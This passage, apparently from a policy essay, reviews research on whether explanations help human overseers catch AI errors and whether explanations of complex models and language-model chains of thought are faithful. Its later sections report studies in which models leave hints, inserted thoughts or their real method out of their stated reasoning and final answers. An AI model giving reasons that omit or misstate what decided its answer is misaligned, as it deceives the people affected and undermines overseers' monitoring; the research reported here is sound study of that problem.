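The case for a graded rule assumes that deeper explanations lead people to correct more wrong decisions. If they don't, the earlier cost-benefit argument gives no reason to require them, however high the stakes. Supporters of simple models similarly assume that a loan officer who can follow the whole calculation will notice when it goes wrong. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with participants acting as overseers. They commonly find that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI system, including when it is wrong.

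### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and is right 80% of the time. A doctor accepts or overrides each answer. Without explanations, she accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% and 65%. The figures are invented, but real experiments have produced similar patterns. Over 1,000 cases, her decisions look like this:

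| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 760 |
| Right answers overridden | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 130 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 100 | 70 |
| Correct final decisions | 820 | 830 |

Her accuracy rises from 82% to 83%, so the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But the wrong answers she accepts also rise, from 10% to 13% of all cases, because she agrees with the system more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

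This matters most when accepted errors do more harm than needless overrides. An override often leads to a second look, such as another scan or a colleague's opinion, so a needless one may only waste some time, whereas an accepted error reaches the patient without that check. The explanations prevent 40 needless overrides and add 30 accepted errors, so they do more harm than good once an accepted error is over a third more harmful than a needless override. If it is ten times as harmful, the total harm rises from 1,080 units (100 × 10 + 80) to 1,340 (130 × 10 + 40), even though the doctor's accuracy has improved.

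Average accuracy is even more misleading when the AI system is better. If the system is right 98% of the time and the doctor behaves as before, explanations raise her accuracy from 89.2% to 93.8%, but the hospital would get 98% if she accepted every recommendation. The main reason to keep her in the process is to catch the 2% of decisions the system gets wrong, and explanations reduce the share of those errors she catches from 50% to 35%.

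### Persuasive explanations

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked helpful. They chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Some of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with AI advice that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from a US law school entrance test, with AI advice that was right 65% of the time.

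Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, explaining its chosen answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions. It made them about 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

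Bansal and colleagues also tried fuller explanations that gave the evidence for the two most likely answers. People who saw these were less inclined to follow the AI when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. People who doubt the AI's answer to a hard question still have to work out the right one.

The AI in that study was a small language model, now long out of date. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with GPT-5.1, a far more capable model. Its 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The cases were selected so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or both.

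| What participants saw | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 24.2% | 14.1% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 20.9% | 15.9% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 21.1% | 15.0% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 17.0% | 16.1% | 66.9% |

All the figures are shares of all decisions. Accuracy rose with each addition, but people also accepted more wrong answers each time. Between the first row and the last, needless overrides fell by 7.2 points and accepted errors rose by 2 points. The fullest display would therefore do more harm than good if an accepted error were more than about 3.6 times as harmful as a needless override.

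The rise in accepted errors is less certain than the fall in needless overrides. People who saw explanations accepted 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't, a statistically significant difference. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for the separate verdicts, which reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement made this no more likely. In a real system, agreement might be some evidence that the advice is right.

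Even the best group did worse than the AI alone. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### What the reviews found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better at the task. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

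How good people were at the task mattered much more. In one experiment, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another with the same design, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to disagree with the AI. If so, an experienced loan officer with no explanation might catch more errors than a novice with a very good one.

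The same three researchers have since built a review that AI agents update by finding studies and extracting the results. It covers only generative AI, such as language models. Its October 2026 version, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

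This is the best recent evidence for explanations, and it suggests that those written by language models may be more useful than the highlighted words used in earlier studies. But the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in several other ways. A larger average gain also doesn't show that people caught more errors. In the tumour example, accuracy rose even though the doctor let more errors through.

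### Seeing the whole model

The bank's three-input formula is a very deep explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar formula. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added up either two or eight weighted inputs. Some saw the inputs and weights, and others saw only the predicted price.

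The test cases included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than those who saw only the prediction, even though seeing it should have made the mistake easy to find. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average. In both experiments, participants who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

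The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated every price before seeing the formula, and those who then saw the weights were just as good at correcting mistakes as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants were also told that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This improved their estimates, and seeing the weights no longer did detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who were busy with the weights hadn't noticed that the apartment was unusual.

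The loan officer could make the same mistake. She might check that 40 + 30 − 6 − 10 is 54 but not notice that the income figure covers six months of parental leave. A one-line warning that the applicant's income had dropped sharply that year could be more useful to her than the whole formula. In Belton and colleagues' credit experiment, the better-informed participants made worse judgements, which also counts against giving overseers everything.

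These results weaken one of Rudin's arguments for simple models, but not all of them. Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. The researchers also chose the strange apartments by working out from the weights where the formula would fail. They had time to study the model, as an auditor would, while the participants had a dozen prices to estimate for a flat fee. A readable model may therefore help an auditor more than an overseer with a queue of cases.

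### Clinicians and biased models

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments, so experts might do better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

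Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They saw predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others, and half the clinicians also saw explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. They could highlight irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have made a clinician suspicious, but most of the damage to clinicians' diagnoses remained.

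The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a plausible range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points below their accuracy without any AI. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. They can't tell from a coloured patch over a patient's bones that the model is using age as a shortcut. A sentence stating this might have worked better, though the study didn't test one.

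Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this study among the more reliable in its field. That review judged only 16% of the studies it assessed to be at low risk of bias.

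### Explanations that are easy to check

Experiments with mazes have had more encouraging results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its route on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI's answer was wrong.

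In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it made them accept wrong answers less often. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a route through it, so the drawing saves little work. In a huge maze, checking the drawn route is much easier than searching for the exit.

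Other participants got the same route in words, as a list such as "left, up, right". The list was as specific and complete as the drawing but much harder to check, and it worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it went through a wall. None of the participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer, though there were only 15 of them.

Being easy to check therefore seems to matter more to an overseer than the other three things that make an explanation deep. A benefits system could highlight the sentence it relied on in a claimant's letter, and an officer could read that sentence in seconds. A long account of how the system weighs evidence might be more complete, but it would take more effort to check, and the officer might catch fewer mistakes with it.

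Mazes, however, make errors unusually easy to catch, because a wrong answer always leaves a visible flaw in the explanation. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the reasons can be consistent with a file that is itself wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which visible inconsistencies in an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. That fits the maze results, but people can use such inconsistencies only when the system's mistakes produce them.

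Another approach is to make people think before they agree. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and supporting information in the usual way. Others had to think first, for example by forming their own view while they waited for the suggestion.

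| When the AI was wrong | Accepted its suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Usual display | 64% | 8% |
| Made to think first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Making people think first more than tripled the share of the AI's wrong cases that they got right, but people who had never seen the AI's suggestion still did much better. Over all cases, including those the AI got right, accuracy was almost the same with the two displays, at 56% and 57%, compared with 42% without AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forced pause also made people less willing to accept correct suggestions. The pause could still be worthwhile in a hospital where accepting a wrong suggestion does serious harm, but not in an office where most errors are minor.

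The apartment study supports the same idea, since seeing the weights no longer hurt people who had made their own estimates first. A rule could require people to make a judgment before seeing the AI's output, without requiring any particular depth of explanation. For example, a bank could have the loan officer record a provisional decision before the score appears, at least for mortgages.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that what works also varies by task. A single legal standard for explanations could therefore suit some kinds of decisions and fail for others.

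### When more is at stake

If people check more carefully when a mistake would cost more, explanations might work best in the high-stakes cases where a graded rule demands them. The maze researchers tested part of this with 114 people, who earned one cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. They also accepted fewer when they saw the drawn route, as before. The study tested these as two separate effects, so it didn't establish whether an explanation helps more when the reward is larger.

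Later results are less encouraging. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. With AI advice available, they almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and became more confident. In the three experiments that varied whether participants were paid for accuracy, payment led them to ask for advice less often, answer more accurately and admit ignorance somewhat more. But access to AI reduced their willingness to say "I don't know" by about as much as it did without payment. These experiments tested advice rather than explanations, so they show only that higher stakes don't remove the influence of an AI's answer.

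In both sets of experiments, the person who decided also received the reward. When a loan officer accepts an AI system's wrong refusal, the applicant bears the loss. Higher stakes for the applicant will make the officer more careful only if she cares about the applicant or the bank holds her responsible for mistakes. Small bonuses are also a weak substitute for the stakes of a diagnosis or a prison sentence, which researchers can't ethically impose on volunteers.

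Feedback may matter as much as rewards. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked repeatedly with AI advisers. When participants learned the correct answer each time, they adjusted to how good the advice was. When they didn't, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

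Overseers often work without such feedback. A bank's loan officers, for example, rarely learn which refusals were wrong. Regularly showing them a sample of independently checked cases could provide some feedback, and might improve their judgement more than a longer explanation of each score would. The studies of length by Steyvers, Friedman and their colleagues, described earlier, also give little reason to prefer long explanations.

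### People on the receiving end

A specific explanation could help the person affected by a decision a lot, even if it did nothing for the person overseeing it. A refused loan applicant already has a motive to doubt the decision, so she is less likely than the loan officer to accept a wrong refusal out of laziness. She may also know things that nobody at the bank knows, such as that a missed payment on her file is someone else's. Her difficulty is finding out what to dispute, and a specific explanation could show her.

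There is much less research on whether explanations help the people affected by a decision catch errors than on whether they help overseers do so. The credit experiment by Belton and colleagues comes closest, but its participants judged other people's applications, so they lacked a real applicant's main advantage, which is being able to recognise a false entry in the file from memory.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and from an apartment building with mostly retired residents. The interviewees had to decide whether an organisation should adopt either an algorithm that predicts people's chances of employment or a health-monitoring wristband for older people. They could ask a researcher any question in person. Their confidence rose after the researcher answered, but many had trouble finding the information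 they needed or judging how well they had understood it, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else.

Interviewees who thought the system risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. This matters for the graded rule because it suggests that, as the stakes rise, people may want more justification for using a system, not just more detail about the model. The sample is small, though, and the interviewees were deciding whether to adopt a system, not disputing a decision about themselves.

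Many other studies measure how people feel about an explanation. In one that the medical imaging review rates highly, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactual ones reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* had 80 students play patients whom a simulated AI wrongly diagnosed with irritable bowel syndrome, then diagnosed with coeliac disease weeks later. Satisfaction matters to patients, but it doesn't show that they would have questioned the first diagnosis. Trust can even be a bad sign, since in *To Trust or to Think* people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace.

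Giving people an empty explanation would test whether their satisfaction depends on what an explanation contains. Suppose a bank writes that it "assessed your application against our lending criteria", which gives no reason for the decision. If applicants found this as satisfying as a real reason, their satisfaction would be poor evidence of whether they could contest the decision. Evidence on such explanations is scarce. The written routes in the maze studies are a partial substitute, since they were so tedious to follow that many people probably ignored them. People given these routes didn't accept more wrong answers than people given no explanation, so adding text to an answer doesn't always make people trust it more.

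False reasons may be more dangerous than empty ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people discussed them with the AI and already felt confident of the right answer. False arguments worked just as well on people who lacked that confidence or saw only fixed hints. A bank's letter to a loan applicant is closer to a fixed hint than to a conversation. An applicant who knows she has never missed a payment can reject a claim that she has, but she would struggle to recognise a false reason about how lenders assess risk.

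Appeals would be the best measure of whether explanations help the people affected by a decision. But good figures on appeals are hard to find, even for loan refusals, which American lenders have explained in letters for about fifty years.

### The European regulator's view of oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the paper lists several common but mistaken assumptions, including that explainable AI is enough for effective oversight. The Supervisor warns that explanations can increase overtrust and may not reveal when a system is unsuited to an unusual case. The paper cites a 2021 study in which clinicians chose the right antidepressant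 treatment significantly less often after seeing wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

Overseers also need the practical ability to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers were formally allowed to change the results, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidance and pressure from above often kept them from doing so. A deeper explanation of each result would have added to their reading without giving them more time for it.

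The Supervisor recommends enough time for review, proper training, and a second person to check critical decisions. It also recommends simple models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, arguing that people can oversee them more easily. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people overseeing a very simple formula missed its worst mistake until a message drew their attention to the strange apartment. Simple models still have advantages for auditors, but overseers may also need warnings about unusual cases. The paper, which isn't binding, calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works, and these would help settle the dispute.

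### A trial that could settle the matter

A benefits office or a bank could run a much better test than any of these. It would take old cases whose correct outcome a panel of experts had since established, and mix them into its officers' ordinary work without telling them which were which. The officers would then treat the stakes as real, and nobody would suffer from their mistakes. The office would randomly assign each case to one of four displays:

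- the AI's answer alone;
- the answer and a short reason;
- the answer and a deeper explanation; or
- the answer alone, with as much extra time as the deeper explanation takes to read.

The last group is necessary because the extra minutes alone might help. Half the cases would involve small losses and half severe ones, such as the loss of a home. For each level of stakes, the office would report how many wrong answers the officers overrode and how many right ones they accepted.

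Such a trial would have to be large. Under the usual formula for comparing two proportions, each group needs about 1,560 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share that officers catch. That means 7,800 cases per group if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 78,000 if it is right 98% of the time. The used-car experiment had about 480 wrong answers with explanations and 480 without, so it could easily have missed a difference of this size. The office could add errors to save money, but officers who kept seeing mistakes would probably become more suspicious than usual.

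A second trial would test letters to people who were refused. Every letter would say how to appeal, and the office would randomly assign each person a letter with no explanation, an empty explanation, the main reason, or a deeper account. The expert panel would review all the refusals independently and later correct the wrong ones, so that nobody lost out permanently because of a poor letter. The main result would be the share of wrongly refused people who appealed and won. The office would also need to count appeals from people who were rightly refused, since a letter that made everyone appeal would be expensive and would delay the valid appeals.

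There would be a good case for the graded rule if deeper explanations led to more corrections than short ones. The improvement wouldn't have to be greater in severe cases, because correcting the same share of errors prevents more harm when each error is worse. If short explanations worked as well, the same modest duty for everyone above a threshold of stakes would make more sense. And if officers with extra time caught as many errors as officers with deeper explanations, the office should hire more officers so that each has more time.

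## Whether explanations of complex models are faithful

A graded rule requires the deepest explanations where a wrong decision does the most harm, and organisations often use complex models for those decisions. A deeper explanation is of little use if it is false. With an ordinary prediction model, such as the bank's neural network, the main difficulty is that many explanations fit the same decision. Language models can also give reasons that omit whatever decided the answer.

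### Several explanations of one refusal

In the earlier SHAP example, the bank's network deducted another 12 points from anyone with both a low income and a missed payment, and SHAP assigned 6 of those points to each factor. Other reasonable methods divide the 12 points differently.

| Method | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 6 | 6 |
| Changing one input at a time | 12 | 12 |
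| LIME, with small changes to income | 0 | 12 |

The applicant would get all 12 points back if she had either a higher income or a clean record, so a method that changes one input at a time assigns the full 12 to each. LIME uses only applications similar to hers. Suppose it varies her £30,000 income by no more than £2,000, and the network counts anything below £35,000 as low. Every altered copy then still has a low income, so only the missed payment seems to matter. All of these results are calculated correctly, but the methods measure slightly different things, and nothing in the network determines which is the right one to measure.

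In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. SHAP gave age a large role, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains first.

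Explanations can also differ between models that make nearly the same decisions. Two models of how diabetes progresses agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On a German credit dataset, a typical complex model had more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. When Bordt and colleagues tried one model's counterfactuals on another model of similar accuracy, fewer than half still worked.

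They also trained one model to recognise breast cancer, with 96% accuracy, and another on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a doctor couldn't have told from the explanation whether the model had learned anything about cancer. This doesn't prove that SHAP was unfaithful, because it may have described both models correctly.

### When the bank has something to lose

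This variety does little harm when everyone wants the same thing. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants doctors to find the software's mistakes, so it has good reason to pick the most useful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may have to defend the refusal against the applicant, so it would rather pick an explanation that gives her nothing to dispute. Bordt and colleagues call the second setting adversarial and argue that most legal duties to explain apply in such settings.

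The bank can influence the explanation without lying, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the group it compares the applicant with, and defend each choice as reasonable. In the first loan example, the choice of comparison group changed which input ranked first. In an example that Bordt and colleagues constructed, that choice moved almost the whole effect from one input to another. A bank worried about a discrimination claim could look for a comparison group that made the input at issue hardly count.

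An outside examiner would have trouble catching this. To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, she has to run the model on her own cases. But if she can do that, she can test it for discrimination directly and ignore the bank's explanations. Even with the source code and the training data, she couldn't say which explanation was correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who won't allow the bank any discretion have to ban black-box models.

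Their argument about examiners is convincing, but it proves less about explanations than their title suggests. Examiners can't choose between several true explanations, but they can reject a false one, such as a letter that cites the applicant's short time in her job when the model has no input for employment. The applicant can't run the model herself, so if the bank has checked that an income of £36,000 would have got her the loan, telling her so gives her true information she can use, even if the bank chose that counterfactual over a hundred others.

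### Explaining a refusal and showing it was wrong

Even if the bank is honest and picks its method fairly, the applicant may still want to know whether the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular methods can't show her this. They examine counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a few facts about a case that are enough to determine the model's decision for similar cases.

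People usually judge such explanations by common sense. If, according to LIME, asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's score, she may well conclude that the model is broken. But LIME's formula summarises how the model scores many altered copies of her application. Even if larger loans are always riskier, the odd result proves only that the model's risk estimate is wrong for at least one of those copies. Its estimate for her own application may be correct. Most models make some errors, and the bank could fairly reply that this is no reason to reverse her refusal.

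Counterfactual explanations may also fail to show whether a rejection was wrong. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant but would have accepted someone almost identical who earned slightly more. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. The intuition that similar people should get the same decision can also mislead. A bank may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract.

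Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give the bank a reason to change its decision by its own standards. The most straightforward is evidence that the data was wrong. If the applicant proves that the missed payment was her flatmate's, the bank can rerun the original formula without it and get 64 points, which is above the pass mark. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people try a limited number of corrected inputs on the model.

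She could also offer evidence the model didn't have, such as a letter from her employer confirming that her income will rise after parental leave. This is harder to use because none of the bank's models take the letter as input, so she has to persuade a person that it matters.

The last kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank's usual training process could have produced any of 100 networks, all about equally accurate, and 30 of them would have accepted her. If her data supports a refusal, those 30 are wrong about her, and if it supports acceptance, the other 70 are. Either way, a network picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The refusal may still have been right, but it depended partly on an arbitrary choice of network.

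Freiesleben and colleagues say that EU data protection law arguably gives people rights to all this already, though they accept that training many models and answering every submission would be a burden. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and leave open who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

Their argument exposes a weakness in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which based the right to an explanation mainly on people's need to contest decisions but suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal also needs to see her data.

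### Planting a hint

A language model can seem much easier to explain than the bank's network. Before it answers, it can write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that reads rather like the arithmetic of the three-input formula. To find out whether that text reports what produced the answer, researchers plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
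2. They ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose the model changes its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. Its rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint may have had no effect on them.

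Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option always appeared in the same position in the example questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions too, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

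Extra training taught later models to write much longer reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans marked the suggested answer with a black square and found that these models mentioned the hint more often than older ones, though still in a minority of cases. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint, from a user's suggestion to an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs.

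| How often the reasoning mentioned the hint | Black squares, 2025 | Six kinds of hint, 2025 | Six kinds of hint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 39% | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | – | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | – | 89.9% |

The last two rows show the lowest and highest rates among Young's 12 models. The row for DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative, because the same model scored from 25% to 75%. Part of the difference comes from the hints and part from the scoring, since someone has to decide whether a vague remark counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum rate would therefore also have to specify the hints and the scoring method.

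The type of hint matters in practice. The models Young tested mentioned a user's suggestion in only 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. If a loan officer types "this one looks risky to me" before asking for an assessment, the model may agree with her and give reasons that omit her remark. She would then take its answer as independent support for her own view.

### What reaches the applicant

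Most people affected by a decision would see only the final answer, or a letter based on it, and never the chain of thought. Using a simple keyword search, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that kept the reasoning could therefore know much more about a refusal than the applicant could learn from her letter.

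Asking a model directly doesn't reliably reveal why it gave an answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting a thought into the model's reasoning, such as that it should avoid naming Lincoln. The models then usually avoided that answer, and the study measured how often they disclosed the reason.

| Model | Plausible inserted thought | Extreme inserted thought |
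|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | about 71% | 17.9% |

Disclosure was lowest for the extreme thoughts, the ones an applicant would most want to know about. If an organisation asks its model to explain a refusal afterwards, the answer may read well but omit the worst reason.

These figures come from models with public weights. The newest commercial models are harder to test because most show users only a summary of their reasoning.

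### Why the text and the computation come apart

Barez and colleagues first published their argument in July 2025. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every critical cause of that answer. They also look for sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a chain of thought can accurately describe bad reasoning.

Real chains can fail each of these conditions. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 cm, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next step without comment. The answer is right, but following the written steps would not produce it. In other cases, a step has no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing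 that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Barez and colleagues think a chain of thought can be unfaithful partly because of how language models work. A model runs many calculations at once and may reach the same answer by several routes, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps. Training models to be more faithful has had only partial success. Bigger models may not solve the problem either, since their explanations could sound more convincing without being more faithful.

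Many researchers nevertheless rely on the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and judged that 21.7% made claims that depend on the reasoning being faithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

This standard may seem unfair, since people also rationalise their decisions. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check a professional's account against documents, and that a model can be trained to keep its stated reasons apart from its real ones, while people usually are not. We are also allowed to inspect a model but not to search an official's brain, though this point is fair only to the extent that inspection works.

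### Leaving something out

Critics say the hint test treats every omission as a falsehood. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They ran the test on several small and medium-sized models, where it labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful, and then examined the same cases in other ways.

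In one experiment, researchers asked the model the same question without the hint, but gave it the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. The hinted answer still became more likely. The reasoning had therefore carried some of the hint's effect, even though it never mentioned the hint, so it wasn't just a justification made up afterwards.

They also sampled the reasoning many times. One model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. Repetition made little difference to the small models when the hint was black squares or hidden metadata. Some omissions therefore seem to result from compression, while others persist across repeated samples.

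The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations matters more to a researcher who wants to know how a model works than to someone who has lost a benefit. A letter that omits the real reason will mislead her either way. She also gets only one letter, whereas an auditor could sample many and look for reasons that appear in only some of them.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

The defence of chain of thought is stronger for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models very hard maths questions with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to decipher. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. The model plausibly omitted both its steps and any mention of the clue in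 only three of those runs.

METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it showed the main steps, even if it falsely described the clue as coming from a dream. An examiner might accept that standard because she could still see what the model had done, but an applicant who believed the text could be misled. METR also found that another model could nearly always detect from the reasoning whether a clue had been used, even when the clue was simple and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it.

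These results make chains of thought more credible for some high-stakes decisions than for others. A model that applies ten pages of benefit rules to a claimant's work history probably has to write out the steps, and an officer can check them. But a foreign name or a postcode in a poor area can influence the model without any written reasoning. Such influences resemble the simple hints, which models often leave out of their chains of thought. They can also affect a single step in a long and otherwise faithful chain, such as when the model decides which of two conflicting letters to rely on.

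### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's computation directly rather than its written explanation. In circuit tracing, they map which internal features influence one another and the answer as the model processes a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

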